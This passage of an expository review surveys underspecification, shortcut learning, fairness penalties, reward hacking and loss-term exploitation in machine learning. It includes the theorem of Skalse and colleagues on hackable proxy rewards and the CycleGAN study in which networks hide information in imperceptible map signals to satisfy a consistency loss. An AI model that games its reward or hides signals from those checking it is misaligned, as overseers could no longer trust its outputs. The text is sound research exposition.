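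D'Amour and colleagues begin with a simulated epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Growth is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 1.2 and D is 1. Yet at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which they started the optimiser.

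They then trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test pictures the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

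The variation among the 50 copies matters more than the drop in their performance. If a shortcut improves prediction on the training distribution, every well-trained model should use it and fail in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for that data had to use it. The 50 copies, however, could be robust without losing accuracy on the training distribution, and chance differences in training made some more robust than others.

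For language, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated strongly with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation (0.21, with a confidence interval that reached zero).

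That last figure offers some support for better objectives. If accurate models do not need strong gender associations, a term that discourages them may reduce accuracy only slightly, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend constraining training towards the behaviour an application requires. But someone has to think of each behaviour before training can be constrained towards it. When they adapted the same five copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored within about a point of each other on the standard test, but their results on most pairs of stress tests were only weakly correlated. Choosing the copy that handled negation best, for example, would have helped little with spelling errors.

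These models are much smaller than current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier trained on far more pictures, which was much more accurate on every kind of corrupted picture they report. The spread between copies shrank from 2.4 points to 0.8 on pixelated pictures, but grew from 0.8 points to 1.9 on pictures with altered contrast.

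### Which rule training selects

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which rule networks usually learn when the objective leaves a tie. Their set-up, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by one feature and then have to switch to another. In the training pictures, an object's colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict which of three classes the picture belonged to. The test pictures mixed the features freely, so a network's answer to a small blue triangle, for example, showed whether it relied on size, colour or shape.

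All three types of network the researchers tried relied on colour far more than on any other feature, and this held across ten random starting points. Networks of two of the types relied on colour so heavily that they did no better than chance when scored on any other feature. When the researchers left colour out of the training design, the networks relied mainly on size.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order in which networks prefer features to complexity. They searched one family of networks for the smallest that could memorise the labels for each feature. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 could not memorise the orientation labels. Earlier theoretical work suggests that simple rules correspond to far more parameter settings than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. Consistent with this,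 networks restarted some distance from an orientation solution moved to colour, while those restarted at a similar distance from a colour solution stayed with colour. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from four features of computer-drawn shapes, and parameter counts are only a rough substitute for the complexity that the theory describes.

The researchers also used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the labels equally well. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none of the three dominated as colour had. A protected attribute can therefore become the main shortcut even when it predicts the labels no better than other attributes do.

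The random seed made little difference in these experiments but a large difference in those of D'Amour and colleagues. The results are compatible if chance determines which rule a model learns when the rules are similarly complex, but the model almost always learns a much simpler rule when there is one.

The features in WCST-ML were all perfect predictors. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a better predictor is available. The paper describes a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples, each with a label of +1 or −1 and 300 inputs. One input was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label in 90 per cent of cases, multiplied by 10 to make it easy to learn. The other 298 were noise. The classifier got every training example right, with a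 loss of around a billionth. On test data where the shortcut matched the label in only 10 per cent of cases, the classifier's accuracy was below 40 per cent, worse than guessing.

The loss could not prevent this, because a classifier that used only the perfect input could also have brought it arbitrarily close to zero. The optimiser determined which classifier was learned. An example's margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear classifier can get every example right, gradient descent on the usual log-loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

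The perfect input needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. It gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, about a tenth of the examples, but the classifier can correct those by memorising their noise. With d noise inputs, weights fitted to the exceptions raise the exceptions' margins roughly in proportion to d, but change the margins of the other examples only in proportion to √d. If d is large enough, the shortcut and the memorised noise together add less to the sum of squares than the perfect input does. The memorised noise does not help on new examples, where the classifier got only about 30 per cent of the exceptions right.

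Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect input if three main conditions hold. The exceptions must make up less than a tenth of a sufficiently large sample, there must be enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions, and the shortcut must be large enough in scale. The proof does not require the classifier to have more parameters than examples, which researchers often blame for shortcuts.

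Their remedy, however, is another term. If every example must have the same margin and there are more examples than inputs, the only linear solution is to use the perfect input alone, because relying on the shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. One way to encourage equal margins is to add λ · f(x)² to the loss, where f(x) is the classifier's score. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, this raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy from 70.8 to 80.5 per cent. On photographs of celebrities, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.8 to 81.4 per cent. These are averages over two runs, and the standard method's results varied a lot between runs on the celebrity data.

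The penalty changes which of the available solutions the optimiser reaches, though it does not measure the shortcut and measures the intended outcome no better than the original loss did. This is a success for the practice of adding terms, but Puli and colleagues could choose this penalty only because they had worked out which solutions the optimiser tends to reach and could assume that some feature fully determines the label.

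### Proxy rewards and the set of all policies

In reinforcement learning, a theorem supports the claim that measurements cannot determine behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and policies that may assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. They prove that if two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, either one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the theorem also applies to composite objectives. Whatever the weights, the sum is unhackable with respect to the true reward only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or ranks them all equally.

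The cleaning robot's reward of 1 for every room was unhackable against true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but only because the robot had to decide definitely which rooms to clean. The reward becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. If it cleans the attic for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.2, its expected reward is 1.2 and its expected true value is 1.3. That is a slightly higher reward than the 1 it would get for cleaning only the kitchen, but a much lower true value than the kitchen's 2.

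The proof is simplest for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Take an unhackable pair of rewards, neither of them constant, with a policy π⁺ that is best on both and a policy π⁻ that is worst on both. Let π(λ) follow π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise, so both rewards rise steadily with λ. Any policy π then scores the same as some π(α) on the first reward and some π(β) on the second. If α is less than β, choose δ halfway between them. The policy π(δ) does better than π on the first reward and worse on the second, which cannot happen if the pair is unhackable. The same argument works if α is greater than β. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

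Policies that choose afresh at every step need a different argument, because a mixture of two of them is usually not a policy of the same kind. Skalse and colleagues use visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its visit counts. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The theorem therefore holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. The set of policies that score close to the maximum contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

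Restricting the policies further, to a finite set, can avoid this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has a non-constant partner that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this result to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The result fails, for example, when there are only two policies and they differ in true reward, because any second reward that is not constant on them either ranks them the same way and is equivalent, or ranks them the opposite way and is hackable.

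*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such a restriction, proving that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected proxy. This guarantee is modest, but it covers the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to replace the reference policy. The general result for finite sets is less useful in practice because it shows that a suitable proxy exists without showing that the designer's proxy is suitable.

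It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to large neural networks. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts to respond to, so the policies it can reach form a lower-dimensional subset of all policies and contain no open set. For infinite sets without an open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a simplified, unhackable reward and another in which the same simplification fails. The theorem alone therefore does not prove that every imperfect reward for a language model is hackable.

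Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because the reversals that make it hackable may rarely arise in training. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, which would score badly on dishes but well on what people want. They cite Pan and colleagues, who hand-built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

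## Does a fairness term change what a classifier relies on?

A fairness term in a loss measures only how often each group gets a positive decision. People usually add one hoping that the classifier will stop relying on sex or race, directly or through a stand-in such as hair length, but the loan scenarios of Hardt and colleagues show that very different rules can produce the same rates. A classifier can reduce the measured gap without closing the real one, or accept men and women at the same rate overall while rejecting most young women. It can also infer each person's sex and hold men and women to different standards, or make more mistakes about everybody. Researchers have observed most of these outcomes in trained models.

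### Surrogates that miss the real gap

A typical classifier gives each person x a score f(x) and accepts those whose score is above zero. One popular surrogate for demographic parity, the linear relaxation, compares the groups' average scores instead of the shares accepted:

|mean of f(x) in group A − mean of f(x) in group B| ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest difference that the designers allow. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that a classifier can satisfy this condition perfectly and still be very unfair. Four applicants in each group are enough to see why:

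| | Scores in A | Scores in B | Difference in mean score | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 added to every score | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 added to every score | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In each group, one extreme score balances the other three, so the surrogate is zero even though A's acceptance rate is three times B's. Adding a constant to every score moves both means equally, so the surrogate stays at zero. But as the constant grows, the real gap goes from 50 points in A's favour to 25 points in B's favour, and then disappears.

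The same thing happened on real data. CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "black hair" or "eyeglasses". Lohaus and colleagues gave their classifiers 38 of the labels, not the photographs, and trained them to predict whether the person was smiling, with sex as the protected attribute. They set τ to zero. These are the averages over ten runs for the simplest classifiers:

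| Method | Difference in mean score | Real selection gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| SearchFair (their remedy) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The relaxation nearly eliminated the difference in mean score but barely changed the selection gap. The classifier with almost no selection gap had a difference in mean score close to the unconstrained classifier's. On this task, a low value of the surrogate is therefore poor evidence of a small selection gap.

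More flexible classifiers can make the problem worse. In one test, classifiers used Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. With the linear relaxation, a simple classifier had no selection gap between men and women, while a flexible one had a gap of 0.20, compared with 0.21 without any constraint. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible classifier can change a few people's scores by a large amount. This shifts the group means, and hence the surrogate, but changes only a few decisions.

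Their remedy, SearchFair, trains with a surrogate but uses the real gap to choose the surrogate's weight, λ. It adds λ times a signed surrogate to the loss, so raising λ keeps pushing decisions away from the favoured group, even past equality. At λ = 0 the classifier favours one group, and at a large enough λ it favours the other. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg prove that, under some technical conditions, the real gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval, training a classifier at each midpoint and measuring its real gap. Ten steps were enough in the experiments.

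An earlier method also came with a guarantee, but the guarantee was of little use. The method bounds the gap from above with one surrogate and from below with another. On a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds unless the designers allowed a gap of more than 1.13, but the gap is a difference between two shares and can never exceed 1.

SearchFair guarantees a small fairness gap but not accuracy. On Adult, every method that reached parity produced something close to a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. This includes the simple classifier that seemed to succeed with the linear relaxation. Its error was 0.24, the same as a constant classifier's and up from 0.19 without the constraint. In a task about violent crime in US communities, SearchFair cut the real gap between whiter and less white communities from 0.65 to 0.01 for simple classifiers,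 but they lost nearly all their ability to predict crime. Their error rose from 0.16 to 0.33, close to a constant classifier's 0.34.

Designers could count the decisions exactly instead of using surrogates. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) did this in *Fair and Accurate Regression* with mixed-integer optimisation, which can handle yes-or-no quantities without smoothing them. The resulting models often gave many people scores very close to zero. An exact count encourages this because it treats scores of 0.01 and 5 as equal acceptances, and moving someone just across the line barely reduces accuracy. But a slight change in such a person's features reverses the decision, so a model that satisfies parity on its training data can violate it on new data. Looser surrogates partly avoid this problem because they account for how far each score is from zero.

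Deza and colleagues suggest measuring parity at several thresholds, even if only the threshold at zero is used for decisions. For example, the groups must then have matching shares of scores above −1, above 0 and above 1. This tends to push scores away from zero. They used up to 15 thresholds between −3 and 3 on a sample of 1,000 CelebA records, half of which were for training. A fast approximate method with many thresholds did slightly better on the test data than an exact solution with one. The sample is small, but the result supports the view that better terms can help, because the extra thresholds fixed a fault that exact measurement of the original term had introduced.

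### Parity on each attribute but not on their combinations

Even an exact and stable measurement covers only the groups that the designers name. Imagine 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of sex and age group, and a classifier with the following acceptance rates:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Women | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

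The demographic-parity terms for sex and age are both zero, yet a young woman is only a quarter as likely to be accepted as a young man. A loss with these two terms would have the same value for a classifier that made as many errors but accepted half of the people in every combination of sex and age.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Adding a fairness term for each combination of attributes is an obvious fix, and it is easy with four combinations. But ten yes-or-no attributes define 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, because for each attribute a group can require "yes", require "no" or accept either. Many of these groups would contain few people or none in an ordinary dataset, so their acceptance rates would mean little.

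Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each group's gap by the group's size and treat training as a game. A learner proposes classifiers, and an auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, which the learner then has to reduce. They prove that the auditor's search is computationally hard in the worst case, so their practical version uses a heuristic that may miss a group. Their method lets training protect many more groups, but only those defined by the recorded attributes, so someone still has to decide what to record.

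### Networks that infer the group

Developers often use the protected attribute to compute the fairness term in training but do not give it to the model as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) argued that such a model can still treat people differently because of their group, contrary to what several papers had claimed. If the other features x determine the group s, so that s = g(x), a powerful enough model can learn any rule f(x, s) in the form f(x, g(x)), reconstructing the attribute and using it. They demonstrated this with artificial data in which hair length revealed gender. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) takes up their objection.

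They also proved that the most accurate classifier within a given limit on the selection gap has a separate cutoff for each group. To see why, let p be the probability that a person is qualified. Accepting this person is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting instead of rejecting adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected balance of right over wrong decisions. Without a fairness term, the best rule accepts whenever p > ½. Now suppose group A has the higher acceptance rate, and charge μ for each unit of the gap. Accepting one more person from A widens the gap by 1/n_A, where n_A is the size of the group, and accepting one more from B narrows it by 1/n_B. As long as A stays ahead, the best rule is to accept

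from A if p > ½ + μ/(2n_A), and from B if p > ½ − μ/(2n_B)

With 100 people in each group and μ = 20, equal selection gives the groups different cutoffs, 0.6 and 0.4. Two people who each have a 50% chance of being qualified then get different decisions if they belong to different groups.

A network that sees photographs could approximate separate cutoffs by recognising gender from the face. Alternatively, it could meet the fairness term by building an internal representation that carries no information about gender. Lohaus and colleagues set out to discover which of these happens. To the usual prediction error they added λ times the penalty

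(mean of σ(f(x)) in group 1 − mean of σ(f(x)) in group 0)²

The function σ maps every score to a value between 0 and 1, so one extreme score can no longer offset several others as it did under the linear relaxation.

They used the CelebA photographs and nine of the 40 labels. They paired each label, as the target, with each of the other eight, as the protected attribute, giving 72 pairs. For each pair they trained a ResNet50 image classifier at 12 values of λ, or 864 networks in all. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the protected attribute from the output of the network's last layer. They left out networks that gave nearly everyone the same answer because λ was large.

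In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to recover the attribute more accurately as λ rose, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The one exception was far from significant (p = 0.64). If fairness training removed the attribute, the probe's accuracy should have fallen. In networks that predicted whether annotators had labelled a person attractive, the penalty raised the probe's accuracy at recovering gender by more than 8 points, to 98 per cent. The researchers found the same pattern with massaging, an older technique that changes some training labels to equalise the groups and then trains the network in the ordinary way.

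### The two-head model

A probe can find information that a network does not use in its decisions. To investigate use, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that treats groups differently by design. It has two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the target, such as attractiveness. The other, g, predicts the protected attribute, and its training pushes its values towards 0 or 1. After training, a weighted sum gives the decision:

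F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The model accepts people for whom F(x) is above zero. The cutoff for f is therefore −a₂ when g is 0 and −a₁ − a₂ when g is 1. If a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 0.4, a person the network places in group 0 needs f above −0.4, and a person it places in group 1 needs f above 0.6. Anyone with f between −0.4 and 0.6 would get a different decision if the network placed them in the other group. Both heads are linear functions of the same layer, so their sum is too, and the designers can merge them into one head. The finished network has the same architecture as one trained with a fairness penalty, so inspecting the architecture would not reveal the separate cutoffs.

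The two-head model was better than the penalty at reaching parity. The researchers could search for a₁ and a₂ without retraining the network, and they found settings that cut the selection gap by 80 per cent on all eight tasks they compared. On seven of those tasks, none of the 12 values of λ used with the penalty achieved this. When both methods reached the same gap, their accuracy was similar.

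Lohaus and colleagues also used the two-head model to study the penalised networks, choosing a₁ and a₂ for each network so that the model imitated its decisions as closely as possible. On the attractiveness task, the imitation disagreed with the penalised network about as often as two penalised networks trained from different random seeds disagreed with each other. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g and a constant from the penalised network's score recovered the decisions of a network trained without a fairness term, to within the variation between seeds. The penalty's effect on decisions was thus very close to an adjustment for apparent gender.

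Finally, they tested how each person would have been classified in the other group. In the imitation, they replaced the person's value of g with the median value for the other group and left f unchanged. For the fairest networks on the attractiveness task, this changed up to 30 per cent of decisions, while retraining with a new seed changed about 7 per cent. With massaging, up to 35 per cent changed. When the target was smiling, the penalty had reduced the gap only from 0.15 to 0.10. Too few decisions changed for the researchers to tell whether the network treated the groups differently.

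This evidence is strong for populations but weak for individuals. Retrained networks differ in their decisions, so Lohaus and colleagues say they cannot conclude that gender changed the decision for any particular person. The argument about mechanism also has a gap, because they swapped the group in the imitation, not in the penalised network, and two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. The probe found that penalised networks represent gender unusually clearly, which makes a shared mechanism more likely but does not prove it.

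The researchers limit their conclusion to some fairness methods on some datasets. They do not expect it to hold for fair representation learning, which trains a network to remove information about the protected attribute so that any classifier using the representation will satisfy parity. A probe on the final layer should then find little of that information. They did not test these methods, and they leave open whether earlier layers might still separate the groups. They also note that such methods usually lose more accuracy, because making every possible classifier fair is harder than making one fair.

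### When using the group is a shortcut

Defenders of the penalty can reply that if separate cutoffs are the most accurate way to reach demographic parity, a network that infers gender and applies them has found the best solution to the problem its designers set. This solution suits designers who want equal acceptance rates with the least loss of accuracy. But if they wanted gender to play no part in decisions, the network has learned a shortcut, and increasing λ makes the problem worse.

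The rule can also work poorly for designers who accept separate cutoffs. If the network infers someone's gender incorrectly, it applies the wrong cutoff to that person. The adjustment is also fitted to how men and women scored in the training data, so it can leave a gap, or create one in the opposite direction, among applicants for whom the relationship between gender and score is different. An explicit two-head model has the same weaknesses, but its designers can see the size of the adjustment in a₁.

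The law may settle the question if the designers have not. US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (an apparently neutral practice that substantially disadvantages a group). Demographic parity addresses disparate impact, but correcting disparate impact through disparate treatment can itself be unlawful. A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. European law leaves more room for such corrections.

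Lohaus and colleagues argue that the two-head model plainly uses different cutoffs, and that it does not matter whether the network infers the attribute or receives it. They add that courts can infer disparate treatment from systematic differences in how an employer treats similar people. They conclude that a penalised network that makes nearly the same decisions as the two-head model probably breaks the same rule in areas such as employment, education and housing. If they are right, the uncertainty about mechanism matters less, because the evidence concerns behaviour.

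Lohaus and colleagues cite legal scholars who disagree with each other. Kroll and colleagues considered it safest to build non-discrimination into a system's initial design instead of adjusting its scores afterwards. Bent argued that combining racial data with any fairness constraint, even only in training, shows an intention to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, that the answer depends on the particular system and its data.

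They also describe a possible defence. Two people with the same score f(x) are in similar situations only if f measures something relevant. If f comes from biased labels, such as prejudiced managers' past decisions, people with equal scores may differ in merit, and an adjustment for group could bring the decision closer to merit. This defence is narrow, but it shows that whether the network's use of gender corrects an error or introduces one depends as much on the labels as on the fairness term. In 2022, the researchers thought the law would have to change before organisations could safely use these methods in the areas it covers.

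### Equality by making everyone worse off

Separate cutoffs result from demographic parity. Equal opportunity and equalized odds allow a perfect classifier, but Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a different problem with them in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*.

They divide a group's expected error into noise from inconsistent labels, bias from a model's inability to fit the data, and variance, the additional error on new examples. A large image classifier can fit its training set almost perfectly, which removes the bias, and most image datasets record only one label for each picture, so the noise disappears from the calculation. What remains of the difference in error between groups A and B is

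unfairness on new data ≈ |variance in A − variance in B|

On the training set, a large model makes almost no errors on either group, so the error rates are already equal. A fairness penalty computed there has almost nothing to correct and doesn't show which group the model will do worse on with new pictures. Small models still make errors on the training data, and balancing those errors can help on new data too.

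Still, published methods reduce the gap on new pictures. Zietlow and colleagues examined how, using ResNet50 networks on CelebA with sex as the protected attribute. The results below compare an ordinary network with one trained with a squared penalty for the difference in true positive rates. They are percentages averaged over 13 target labels.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
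| Gap in true positive rate | 12.54 | 3.77 |
| True positive rate, better group | 73.88 | 56.11 |
| True positive rate, worse group | 61.34 | 52.34 |
| Accuracy, better group | 94.46 | 94.42 |
| Accuracy, worse group | 90.14 | 87.86 |

The gap that the penalty measures fell by more than two-thirds, but the network became worse at recognising the feature in both groups. Of every 100 people in the worse-off group who had the feature, it now recognised 52 instead of 61. The gap narrowed because the better-off group lost more, about 18 in every 100. This goes beyond ordinary levelling down, because the worse-off group also lost. The accuracy gap widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points, because the group with higher accuracy lost almost nothing while the other lost more than 2 points.

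The penalty was one of the more damaging methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested, and some of the others did not lower true positive rates for both groups. Weighting the training examples raised the worse-off group's rate from 57.09 to 59.74 per cent and lowered the better-off group's from 72.29 to 67.41, which is a real transfer between groups, although accuracy fell slightly in both. Learning a separate classifier for each group on a shared network raised the true positive rate for both groups but lowered accuracy for both. Every existing method they tested reduced the worse-off group's accuracy.

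In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell trace levelling down to the way researchers define fairness. A term that measures only the gap between groups gives the same credit for lowering one group's rate as for raising the other's. They allow that equality might sometimes justify making people worse off, but argue that researchers in the field have not done the measurement and analysis needed to show this. They propose replacing the gap with a floor, which they call a minimum rate constraint:

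minimise error(θ) subject to TPR_A(θ) ≥ r and TPR_B(θ) ≥ r

TPR is a group's true positive rate, and r is the minimum rate the designers will accept. With r at 60 per cent, the ordinary network in the table would pass and the penalised one would fail, despite its smaller gap. A classifier that labels everyone positive would pass too, since its true positive rate is 100 per cent, so Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge a model by the accuracy of its worst-off group. A large network will also meet almost any minimum on the pictures it has memorised, so designers have to check the rate on other data.

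Zietlow and colleagues built this kind of check into training. At each step, their method uses held-out pictures to find the group on which the classifier does worst, then adds synthetic pictures of that group. An image generator makes these by blending similar photographs with the same label. With men and women as the groups, the worse group's accuracy rose only from 90.14 to 90.36 per cent, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 12.54 to 14.28 points. The method helped much more when the researchers defined four groups by sex and correct answer, such as men who are smiling and men who are not. Averaged over 32 labels, accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 61.74 to 68.06 per cent, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 21.99 to 12.27 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.37 to 85.77 per cent, but this time the worst-off group improved.

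## Does an added penalty remove a shortcut or replace it?

Designers also add terms for many purposes other than fairness, and networks can satisfy these in unintended ways too. An early example comes from CycleGAN, which learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without matched pairs.

### A hidden signal in generated maps

CycleGAN trains two networks together. F turns photographs into maps, and G turns maps into photographs. A realism term pushes their output to look like real maps and photographs, but F could satisfy it with a convincing map of somewhere else. The loss therefore also has a consistency term:

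‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

This term is small if converting a photograph x to a map and back returns x unchanged, and converting a map y to a photograph and back returns y unchanged. It is meant to force F to draw what was in the photograph.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even in details that the maps did not show. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had seemed plain. F, the network that turned photographs into maps, was encoding the details there, and G was decoding them to reconstruct the photographs.

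A map has plenty of room for such a code. Suppose a pixel's brightness can rise by 0, 1, 2 or 3 levels out of 256 without anyone noticing. Four neighbouring pixels then have 4⁴ = 256 combinations, enough to record the exact brightness of one pixel in the photograph.

Chu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the maps and measuring how much the reconstructions changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3/256 of the brightness range changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise. Saving a map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. G therefore relied mostly on the faint, fine-grained signal and very little on the visible map.

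The researchers also edited a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding the same change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code was not a simple list of objects.

In the example of the 200 applicants, the hiring policies tied, but here a map without hidden information scores worse than the shortcut. Photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden information cannot bring the consistency term to zero. Giving that term more weight would only increase the advantage of hiding information. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map images to hold the extra information, which would make hiding it unnecessary. They also expect that a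 network somehow prevented from hiding information might learn more meaningful correspondences, but they tested neither idea.

### Differential equations with a flat solution

Physics-informed neural networks have a similar kind of composite objective. They solve differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time or space. The network takes a time and place as its input and outputs an estimate of the quantity there. Designers usually have no examples of the solution away from the start and the boundaries, so they train the network with the loss

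L = misfit to the starting and boundary values + λ · average squared residual

The residual is the amount by which the network's output violates the equation at a randomly chosen point.

Consider an equation for growth that levels off, with a small starting value:

u′ = u(1 − u), u(0) = 0.01

The solution is u(t) = 1/(1 + 99e^(−t)), which reaches 0.5 at about t = 4.6 and then approaches 1. Two wrong answers come very close to it in loss when the time span is 10 and λ is 1:

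| Candidate | Squared misfit at the start | Average squared residual | Value at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | 0 | 0 | 0.996 |
| u = 0 throughout | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| u = 0.01e^(−t) | 0 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |

The flat line u = 0 satisfies the equation exactly, because both sides are zero, and it misses the starting value by only 0.01. The third candidate starts at the right value but decays when it should grow. Because u is so small, this violates the equation only slightly.

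The true solution still has the lowest loss, but a network can only approximate it. If the approximation's residuals have a typical size above 0.0045, the decaying curve has a lower loss than the approximation. That threshold is less than 2 per cent of the true solution's steepest slope, 0.25. More weight on the starting value would rule out the flat line but not the decaying curve. A longer time span lowers the decaying curve's loss further, because it averages the same early violation over more time.

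*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) tested this equation with various reaction rates and found that the network could predict the same value everywhere. The paper also tested convection, in which a flow carries a pattern along. The error was close to 100 per cent once the coefficient for the flow's speed exceeded 10. Changing λ altered the error without solving the problem. A small λ made the loss easier to optimise but led to solutions that violated the equation.

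Some of these failures are not shortcuts, because they score badly. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that on fast convection the optimiser got stuck at a high loss, which correctly indicated that the answer was bad. *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues, 2022) reports wrong answers with a low loss. A fixed point is a state that a system stays in once it gets there, such as u = 0 or u = 1 in the equation above. Every fixed point has zero residual, including unstable ones, which a real system leaves after the slightest disturbance.

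A frictionless pendulum has two fixed points, hanging straight down and balancing upright. Rohrhofer and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of starting angle and time span. When the pendulum started at 100 degrees, one small network design succeeded in 100 per cent of runs with a 2.5-second span, 90 per cent with a 5-second span and none with a 7.5-second span. From 25 degrees, closer to hanging, it failed in every 5-second run. A larger network succeeded in 84 per cent of 7.5-second runs from 100 degrees, but only 1 per cent from 175 degrees, close to upright.

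The researchers then used the equation y′ = y(1 − y²), building the starting value into the network so that only the residual term was left to optimise. They guided some networks with ten correct points for the first half of training, which showed that the design could represent the true solution. For starting values very near zero, the unguided networks learned the wrong solution and reached a lower loss than the guided ones. The wrong solution also had the lower loss in a simulation of fluid swirling behind an obstacle. A network with data for the whole period reproduced the swirls with a loss of 0.000207, while one with data only for the beginning drifted towards a steady flow with a loss of 0.000083.

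### Remedies that change the training or add a penalty

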